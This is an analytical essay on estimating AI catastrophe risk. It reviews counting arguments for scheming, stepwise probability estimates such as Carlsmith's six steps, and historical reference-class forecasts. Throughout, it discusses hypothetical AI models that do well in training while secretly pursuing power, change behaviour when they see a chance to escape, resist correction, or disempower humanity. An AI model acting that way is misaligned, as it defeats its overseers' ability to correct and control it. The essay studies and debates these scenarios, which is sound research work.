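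The strict argument also fails if schemer goals vastly outnumber other goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, so that a random pick would favor schemers by about 10^30 to 1. If one step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage. Carlsmith understands, from an informal conversation, that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But the steps have to push against scheming, and reward alone may not do that, since schemers earn high reward too. He is hopeful partly because scheming takes extra work. A schemer has to figure out what its trainers want and why it should cooperate, while a model that just wants gold coins can pursue them directly.

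Carlsmith is persuaded by a different version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless there is a strong reason to think training wouldn't produce one. The number of goals still matters, though only loosely. For example, a model could in principle behave well because it wants its developers to get raises, but Carlsmith takes that possibility much less seriously because so few goals lead to it. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal" and worries that he may find it convincing only because the people around him take scheming seriously.

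Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that a model will do well in training largely as a way of gaining power later. The estimate assumes that the model somewhat exceeds human ability, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also bases it on other arguments, but he thinks a version of the counting argument underlies most of them.

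### Many motives for the same good behavior

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that training will give an AI goals its developers didn't intend, whether or not it schemes. They explain in the book's online resources that this is because "there are many ways to perform well in training." For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might care about red barns, but it might instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colors, or getting approving looks from its owner. They think it would most likely have a mixture of such drives. All of these drives produce a red barn today, but they could lead to very different behavior once the AI is much smarter and can change its surroundings.

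The barn painter paints because painting happens to satisfy it, not as a pretense, so it would pass an interview about its plans by answering honestly. The claim is easier to believe than the argument for scheming because it doesn't require an AI to understand its training and pretend to go along with it.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another of the book's resource pages, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to expect AI to develop the wrong motives. First, chatbot training data fits "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well. Second, gradient descent tends to strengthen whichever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away, which may be a crude impulse. They think AI systems that flatter their users have picked up such an impulse, and they make the same point about how evolution shaped human desires.

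Their reasons support doubt about what a trained AI wants, but their conclusion is much stronger. They write that an advanced AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The *IABIED Book Review* first presents this combination as puzzling, then explains it by comparing it to a lottery. Someone who has no idea which number will win can still be almost sure that their own ticket won't.

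Counting outcomes gives the odds in a lottery because every ticket has the same chance. It would not if the organizers favored some tickets, and AI developers spend a great deal of money on favoring some goals over others. To conclude that a good result is "vanishingly unlikely", Yudkowsky and Soares need either reason to think that all the goals that pass training are about equally likely, or good evidence that training favors bad ones. The point about easy mechanisms is evidence that training favors bad goals. It raises the probability of a bad result, but it is hard to see how it could make a good one almost impossible.

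### Networks that should have memorized everything

In February 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tried to show in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this style of reasoning fails. They applied Carlsmith's argument to whether networks learn genuine patterns or merely memorize their training examples. A network that learns a genuine pattern has to give particular answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that memorizes can give any answers at all. By the same reasoning, there are "more" networks that memorize, so SGD should produce one. Researchers call this failure overfitting, and before modern AI many of them expected it in large networks.

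Belrose and Pope discuss a network that researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments get all 992 right, and the share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. By the counting argument, the network had essentially no chance of learning to add, but it did learn.

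Belrose and Pope use work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of a normally trained network, which in one example got 98.5% of new cases right. So SGD avoids bad solutions without explicit instruction, even when some are close by. The counting argument also implies that larger networks, which can represent more bad solutions, should do worse on new data, but they usually do better.

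This is a decisive objection to the strict counting argument, which infers that training will produce a certain kind of model because most of the models that pass are of that kind. That inference can't be valid if it fails so badly in a case that people can check.

### How the way of dividing the options changes the answer

Belrose and Pope trace the failure to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one cannot tell apart should get equal probability. They argue that the rule works for dice because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. Someone who applied it instead to every angle at which a die might come to rest would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner.

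They cite several paradoxes, including the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a meter is 1/2. Such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square meter, so the chance is 1/4 if every area is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is. All three calculations treat the possibilities as equally likely, but at most one can be right.

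The same thing happens with alignment. Suppose a developer has trained a model, and exactly one of the goals it might have is the one the developer intended. The table shows three ways to apply the principle of indifference. The last column shows the results after updating on hypothetical evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the model is aligned as if it isn't.

| How to divide the options | Chance of alignment | Chance after the evidence |
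|---|---|---|
| Aligned or not aligned | 1/2 | 99.9% |
| Wants the intended goal, wants something that goes along with it, wants reward, or schemes | 1/4 | 99.7% |
| A million specific goals, one of them intended | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same model and the same evidence. An optimist and a pessimist could both claim to have started from complete ignorance and still finish at 99.9% and 0.1%. To choose between the rows, they would need to know something about how training produces goals, so they could no longer claim complete ignorance.

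Carlsmith noted in his response to the essay that giving up the principle altogether is awkward too. If someone wakes up in one of a thousand identical white rooms, the probability that it is room 734 seems to be one in a thousand, though nobody designed the situation to be fair like a die. He thinks critics should explain why the principle works so well in cases like this before they reject it for AI.

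As a compromise, the philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the facts that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behavior, counting goals might be legitimate even though counting behaviors isn't. That would distinguish the argument about scheming from the one about memorizing. Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't explain behavior in the way this requires. In their view, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and people describe the resulting pattern as a goal. They hold that the AI has no separate "goal slot" that training could fill with a goal such as making paperclips.

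Belrose and Pope argue that even an AI with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any general way. For example, a hospital system might ask a language model for many possible surgical plans, score each one for the risk of a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would find odd ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever. They don't expect it to blackmail the administration into canceling all future surgery.

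Carlsmith replies that human goals do seem to explain human behavior. He buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there, has that aim in mind, and sees that the ticket will get him there. If future AI systems plan in the same way, it will be about as accurate to say that they have goals as to say that he does. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AI systems had goals only in a looser sense. The hospital example is convincing about the system it describes, but the only planning that system does is choosing from a list.

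### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith also disputes what the failed prediction about memorizing shows. He argues that someone who knew nothing about how SGD behaves would have been right to take overfitting seriously. Evidence later proved the prediction wrong, but that doesn't mean that people who still lack evidence about scheming should assign it a low probability.

He returns to Bob, whose city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without other information, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess for where Bob ate. We then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong about the golf, but that is hardly a reason to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

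Bob's case would be different if he had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, because that would reveal a preference about food. Similarly, the success of neural networks would count against scheming if it revealed a bias in SGD that also works against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that bias might be. The usual candidate is simplicity, but a schemer's goal could be very simple. SGD might also favor models that behave the same way during and after training, but a schemer is consistent in one respect, since it pursues the same goal throughout.

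I think Carlsmith is right about this, but his reply protects only the hazy argument.

 It is a reason to keep scheming on the list of serious possibilities, and it doesn't supply a number.

### Counting something other than functions

Some defenders of counting arguments say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work Carlsmith draws on, agreed that nobody should count functions (complete lists of questions and answers). In the comments on their essay, defenders instead started from random computer programs, in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular program n bits long has probability 2^-n, so any given short program is far more likely than any given long one.

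This way of counting gives the right result in the addition example. A random program could pass the 992 training problems by containing either a rule for addition or a random table of answers that happens to be correct in all 992 places. Such a table has a probability of about 2^-14,000. If the rule takes 2,000 bits to write, it is roughly 2^12,000 times as likely as the table, so a program that passes will almost certainly contain the rule.

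Goals may work differently from the random table. One commenter on the essay compares a program that spells out "the goal is helpfulness" with a shorter one that contains only "the goal is", followed by random bits. The table was extremely unlikely to pass its training, but almost any random goal will pass if the AI is capable enough to see that good behavior serves its goal.

This argument is better than the strict one because it explains why scheming might differ from memorizing. But it makes two large assumptions, that the AI is already capable of scheming and that it has something like a goal slot. The commenter concedes that counting provides negligible evidence unless there are other reasons to take scheming seriously, and that the extra computation scheming requires counts somewhat against it. Belrose and Pope's side also sees no reason why arguments about random programs should apply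 to neural networks, which SGD adjusts gradually rather than writing at random.

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, separately objects that counting arguments should measure how much of the space of possible parameter settings leads to each kind of behavior, since different settings can produce exactly the same behavior. Some evidence suggests that this volume is a good guide to what SGD will find. A useful counting argument would have to estimate the volume that leads to scheming, and Turner says nobody understands networks well enough to do so for future models. Turner adds that Hubinger agrees about the lack of understanding, and concludes that the existing arguments provide almost no evidence.

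Turner limits this conclusion to models trained in the ordinary way on text and then lightly on human feedback. It doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and the leading models of 2026 work as agents. Turner also stresses that refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that alignment is easy.

### The dispute in 2026

The same arguments resurfaced after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In January 2026, the *IABIED Book Review* restated the pessimistic case as a small target combined with poor aim. It compared picking a goal at random to shuffling metal parts and hoping for a Boeing 747. The reviewer then described Belrose and Pope's objection, questioned how relevant an analogy with memorizing is to alignment, and found the book's arguments "somewhat more convincing" than the replies, though without much confidence.

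Later that year, SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, used the same airplane example to argue against the pessimists. Creationists argue that a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a 747. They mistakenly calculate the chance of everything falling into place at once, but natural selection works in small steps and keeps what succeeds. Working designs also tend to resemble other working designs. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so evolving one from the other is much easier than making either from scratch.

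Gyges thinks Yudkowsky makes the same mistake about minds that creationists make about evolution, and quotes a 2013 passage in which Yudkowsky discusses what a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do. Developers start from existing systems and human-produced data, most of it full of human concerns, rather than generating goals at random. They can also study each new model before building the next.

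This is a fair criticism of the older writings, and of anyone who infers the probability of catastrophe directly from the size of the space of minds. It is less fair to the barn example, which is about training and doesn't assume that minds are drawn at random. Gyges also allows that small steps could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how far they have moved or how well they understand their current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to make these mistakes. The disagreement is therefore about how well developers understand their own systems, which doesn't depend on the number of possible minds.

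### What a count is worth when training selects

A count can still be part of a sound estimate, provided that something else goes with it:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average chance of selecting each schemer ÷ average chance of selecting each non-schemer)

The numbers here include only models that would pass training. The formula also explains why dividing the options differently changes the answer in the table but shouldn't change a well-informed estimate. If we split every schemer goal into two slightly different ones, the number of schemers doubles but the average chance of selecting each one halves, so the product stays the same. The principle of indifference fails because it sets the second ratio to 1 however finely the goals are divided.

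In Bob's city, Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones by 10 to 1. If he is 50 times as likely to visit any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the odds are 5 to 1 that he ate Mexican food. Estimating what he ate requires knowing his tastes as well as the number of restaurants.

Nobody has measured the second ratio for AI. Training clearly favors some networks strongly over others, or networks would never learn to add, and scheming takes extra work, which is some reason to think training favors honest models. But reward can't separate two models that behave identically in training, however long training runs. More varied training helps where it makes the models behave differently, as it would if the barn painter also had to work in the dark with nobody watching.

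Many goals are consistent with the same good behavior in training, so that behavior is weak evidence about which of those goals a model has. Anyone confident that a model is aligned, or that it isn't, needs further grounds, such as knowledge of what training favors or a way to inspect the model's reasoning.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", but refuting a counting argument can't justify that figure. Someone who drops a bad argument for scheming goes back to whatever they would have believed without it. By Bayes' rule, moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% requires evidence more than 300 times as likely if the model isn't a schemer as if it is. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence against scheming. They say that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior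 sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it can now escape. They add that the language area of a human brain doesn't secretly pursue aims of its own. These are reasonable grounds for lowering an estimate, but they cover them only briefly, and neither comes close to a factor of 300.

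## Estimates built up step by step

A badly aligned model leads to catastrophe only if somebody uses it, it does serious harm, and people fail to stop it. One way to estimate the overall risk is to assign a probability to each step on such a path and multiply them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how having power would affect them. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

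| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
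| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth steps lower the total most. Carlsmith was unsure about the third partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

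He was unsure of the result. Using low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. The first two steps also look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping his other four numbers gives about 10%.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, invited outside reviews of his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects reviews from twelve people, a few of them added later. Their overall estimates of the risk by 2070 range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The median is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's original figure.

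The steps help show where this disagreement lies. Thorstad and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, almost agreed about when such systems would become feasible, at 75% and 77%, so debating how soon AI will advance would do little to bring them closer. But Thorstad gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, while Kokotajlo gave them 75% and 95%. Those two differences alone separate their overall estimates by a factor of more than 140,000.

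In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same steps. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three and much less confident about the rest, giving the fifth only 5%. They gave the sixth 40%, which means many of them doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%.

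### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against this kind of reasoning altogether. He thinks people who list stages and multiply their probabilities tend to make three mistakes, all of which lower the final estimate.

The most important mistake is failing to assume, at each stage, that the earlier ones really happened. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which, the chance of ten heads in a row is 50%, because after the first head the rest are certain. Someone who gave every toss a 50% chance of heads would get about 0.1%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even when the steps aren't independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, but each probability has to take account of what the earlier steps would reveal.

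Yudkowsky's example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies out to about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had gotten through four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. A candidate who has gotten through the early stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

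People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. If 95% is the right probability for each of six steps, the total is 74%. Someone who won't go above 80% for any step gets at most 26%, and could lower that further by dividing the same story into more steps.

The remaining mistake is to leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes his total a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second step. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) partly avoids this mistake by adding the probabilities of two routes. In both, a transformative AI arrives and takes over. In the first it is misaligned, and in the second it is well aligned but won't let people correct it. If arrival, misalignment, resistance to correction and takeover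 each have a 50% probability, the routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, so leaving out the second would miss a third of the risk.

Not everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future medicine can revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a trap. That request is reasonable, because Yudkowsky picked the Trump forecast after it had gone wrong, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

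But Kaufman's defense doesn't fully address the point about surprise. His figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. Another reader pointed out that if they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful field, which would also improve the odds of many later steps. Making adjustments like this across around thirty steps is very hard.

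Judging the whole story at once biases estimates in the other direction. In a 1974 passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They seem to start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. People who read Carlsmith's six steps as one vivid story may therefore overestimate its probability, while multiplying the steps' probabilities may produce an underestimate. Carlsmith similarly says that using fewer premises can hide how many things an argument needs.

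### Does everything have to go wrong, or everything go right?

Soares, who posts as So8res, reverses the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He thinks AI disaster is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it, because survival requires many things to go right together. A leading developer needs a workable plan for using AI to keep the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The developer's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff have to keep the technology from leaking. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

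Soares expects critics to say he is committing the same fallacy in reverse, and he partly accepts this. He grants that his requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. He also admits that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competently people will respond. But he thinks humanity's incompetence would cause failures everywhere at once, and cites the US government's response to Covid as evidence. His 90% therefore depends much more on his low opinion of human competence than on the length of his list.

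The choice between Carlsmith's structure and Soares's can change an estimate a lot. Suppose, for example, that someone gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working.

| How the safeguards are related | Catastrophe if all four must fail | Catastrophe if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 94% |
| Each has an 80% chance of turning out like the one before | 26% | 74% |
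| All work or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

The person's opinion of each safeguard is the same throughout, but in the top row one total is fifteen times the other. Splitting failure into steps gives the low total, and splitting success into steps gives the high one. The gap shrinks as the safeguards become more closely related, and disappears when they either all work or all fail.

The two columns can't both be right, and the real world probably has features of each. An effective worldwide ban might prevent catastrophe even if every other safeguard would have failed. But careful work at one company may achieve little if a rival loses control of its system.

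The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the structure in the first column in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) notes that this reverses the usual approach by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what might prevent it. Despite this pessimistic starting point, giving each of the four a 50% chance produces a risk of only 6%, because any one of them would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

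The 6% estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. Grossi (2025) points out in *What are the odds?* that people would probably use AI to oversee other AI, which works only if the overseers are aligned. If half of the promising oversight methods depend on this, then once alignment has failed, oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the estimate rises to 9.4%. Adding a fifth category for survival stories nobody has thought of, also at 50%, lowers the original estimate to 3.1%. If that category contains four separate stories, each at 50%, the estimate drops to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

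Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's examples, an early accident persuades governments to restrict AI, and research loses its funding. Someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself, and by then the methods for overseeing it are out of date. A conditional probability can account for this effect, but only if the person making the estimate thinks of it.

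The success-first version can also leave out assumptions. A commenter on Soares's post noticed that his list never states one it needs, that a misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Carlsmith's fifth step states a similar assumption explicitly, and he gives it a 40% chance, even after $1 trillion of damage. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how long lists of dangers can also mislead. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a combined risk of 65%. If someone chose 10% only because they were reluctant to go lower, and each route really deserves 2%, the combined risk is 18%.

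Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, still thinks the usual framing makes estimates too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how it could avoid a catastrophe. The difference is large if the danger keeps returning, since a 5% risk in each decade, for example, becomes a 40% risk over a century.

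### When each step is a range

People are usually unsure about the probabilities they give. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that taking this into account makes a low risk much more likely. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that advanced AI arrives. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, about one in twenty were 50% or higher, and Bates's preferred average was 1.6%.

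Low answers have such a strong effect because high ones can't cancel them out. Six steps at 60% each give a total of about 5%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the total to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

But being unsure about each step doesn't by itself lower the overall risk. Suppose two steps both have to happen, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The four combinations give totals of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of these are below 10%, but the ordinary average of all four is 25%, the same total we would get by giving each step 50%. Over many such cases, both steps would happen a quarter of the time, so 25% is the right number for betting.

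Bates instead used the geometric mean of the odds. In this example, that means multiplying the four odds together, taking the fourth root and converting the result back into a probability, which gives about 13%. Critics objected that this is the wrong average for a decision, and that the ordinary average of Bates's own simulations is about 9.7%. (The typical answers behind the 18.7% were also geometric means of odds, which is why they multiply to a higher figure.) One critic imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so the bet makes $5 on average. Bates's method gives about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

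Bates replied that the full spread of results matters more than which average is used. Others defended the geometric mean as a good way to combine forecasts from different people. It may be, but then it would make more sense to combine each person's overall estimate. The simulation pairs one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system, which produces combinations that perhaps nobody believes.

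This matters because the answers may be related. If the two steps in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, the combined probability is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated.

Bates also concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The simulations can't establish that, because they measure how much 42 people disagree, and different respondents would produce different "worlds". They are more useful for finding which steps deserve study. For example, the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group. That step explains most of the difference between the two groups' total risk estimates.

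### Checking whether the framing did the work

A list of steps can act as a prior. Whatever the evidence about AI, the estimated probability of catastrophe will probably be low if someone lists six things that must all go wrong for it to happen, and high if they list six things that must all go right to prevent it.

One check is to estimate the total directly and compare it with the product of the steps. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer Ben Garfinkel says he was surprised that his steps came to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly to allow for the multiple stage fallacy. Bates's respondents gave 23% when asked directly, while their steps came to 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39% and 30%.

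All of these gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, though Kahneman's finding means that the error could be in the direct guess. The gaps are also small compared with the disagreement among the reviewers. Nearly all of the reviewers used the same six steps, so most of the difference between Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates must come from their beliefs about AI.

Another check is to change the number of steps. Carlsmith reduced his argument from six steps to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this ruled out much bias, since he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The test would be stronger if different people estimated the short and long versions without seeing each other's answers.

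A useful check is to calculate the probability of survival as well as the probability of catastrophe, since the two must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 6% for catastrophe from a list of things that must go wrong, and 6% for survival from a list of things that must go right, has left 88% unaccounted for. Most of that 88% covers futures in which some safeguards fail and others hold, and the person still has to estimate how likely those futures are to end in catastrophe.

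## Comparisons with history

Multiplying the probabilities of each step requires estimates for events that nobody has seen, such as people containing an AI that tries to escape. Many forecasters prefer to start with past events. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one, find out how often the outcome occurred in those cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. For example, someone predicting whether a kitchen renovation will run late could first ask how many earlier renovations did, and then consider this particular builder.

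*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to AI that outperforms humans in general. It cites a 1993 essay in which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that the historical method is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate than reasoning about the case itself, when both are applied with equal skill. Superhuman AI has no exact precedent, so Freitas-Groff collected six loose ones. The table gives a weighted average for each over 50 years.

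| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI might control |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Past technologies | 3.9% | 14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 31% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | – |

The species figure starts from the large animals that humans encountered as they spread around the world, about half of which went extinct soon afterward. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by chimpanzees or gorillas, so dividing the human figure among the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and among about 450 species of primate, 0.1%. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith similarly noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

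Known extinction threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The average risk from these threats is probably too low an estimate for AI, because an AI with a goal might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. Freitas-Groff puts little trust in the figures for existing AI and for product defects. To estimate the chance of extinction from existing AI, Freitas-Groff extrapolates from at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people to eight billion deaths, using statistical curves that don't fit the data. The product figures range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, to about 2 in 10 billion, the chance that defective meat kills someone.

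Freitas-Groff combines the classes and estimates the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The same data give a mean of roughly 0.03% using the geometric mean of odds and roughly 4% using an ordinary average. Bates and his critics disagreed over the same choice of method. The weights are also a matter of judgment. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species and the next most to known extinction threats, and presents the estimate as a rough starting point that people should adjust.

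### Why AI control looks likelier than extinction

The estimates for AI control of the resources now available to humans range from 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that these figures were so much higher than those for extinction.

The historical record explains most of the difference. It contains no human extinctions, but it has many cases of a capable newcomer taking a large share of the available resources. Humans use about half of the world's land. Government spending in the United States equals about 44% of the economy, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. Several inventions have transformed how people live. If current trends in automation continued, they would also put AI in charge of much of the economy within decades. It is also easier to take most of a species' habitat than to kill every member of the species.

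The higher range, however, combines two kinds of number, the chance that a major invention transforms the world and the share of resources that some group holds, so it isn't a probability of catastrophe. For example, a government that spends 44% of national income doesn't have a 44% chance of seizing everything. An AI system could also run a third of the economy on people's instructions and leave them better off, and Freitas-Groff accepts that control in this sense might increase what humanity can achieve.

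Freitas-Groff therefore expects the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to be between the two ranges. If doom means only extinction, history gives some support for an estimate of a few percent or less. The estimate should be higher if doom also includes permanent disempowerment, but the historical record doesn't show how much higher, because it is rarely clear from it whether those who lost resources could ever have regained them.

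### How many inventions could have killed everyone?

Past technologies seem like the most natural comparison. Suppose people have made *n* inventions that might have caused human extinction, and none did. Dividing zero extinctions by *n* gives an estimated risk of zero, even when *n* is 1, but surviving one such invention can't justify that much confidence.

Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a prior over the unknown risk. A common choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the record already contained *a* extinctions and *b* survivals. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the average risk for the next invention is:

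mean risk = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is like having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. The formula then becomes 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). The estimate is 50% before any inventions, 25% after one harmless invention, and 5% after nine.

The answer now depends on what counts as a threatening invention. Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for any that could have supported a plausible story about extinction, and counted them in three ways. The table shows the numbers of inventions that the published estimates imply.

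| Method of counting | Threatening inventions | Mean risk from the next one | Highest risk the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening to the past | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |
| Count broad categories | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Count individual inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last column gives the risk per invention at which humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. If each of nine inventions had a 40% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all nine would be 0.6⁹, or about 1%. A record of nine harmless inventions is therefore too short to rule out even fairly large risks per invention.

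Counting individual inventions instead of categories cuts the estimate to about an eighth, even with the same history. Neither count is clearly correct. If a later weapon works much like an earlier one, surviving the second adds little evidence of safety, which favors counting categories. But one category can include several separate dangers. The same problem affects AI, which could count as one invention or as thousands of systems. When Freitas-Groff treated each new system as an independent source of danger, the estimated risk of extinction rose by a factor of ten to a hundred.

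The starting distribution matters just as much. Because the record contains no extinctions, the top of the fraction consists entirely of the imaginary extinctions the analyst put in. After nine inventions, Beta(1, 1) gives an estimate of 9%, while Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts with an average risk of 1%, gives 0.1%. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results from Beta(0.5, 0.5) as an upper bound, since they leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

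### Survivors always find a clean record

People can compile a history of dangerous inventions only if humanity has survived them all. Such a history will therefore never include human extinction, however great the danger was.

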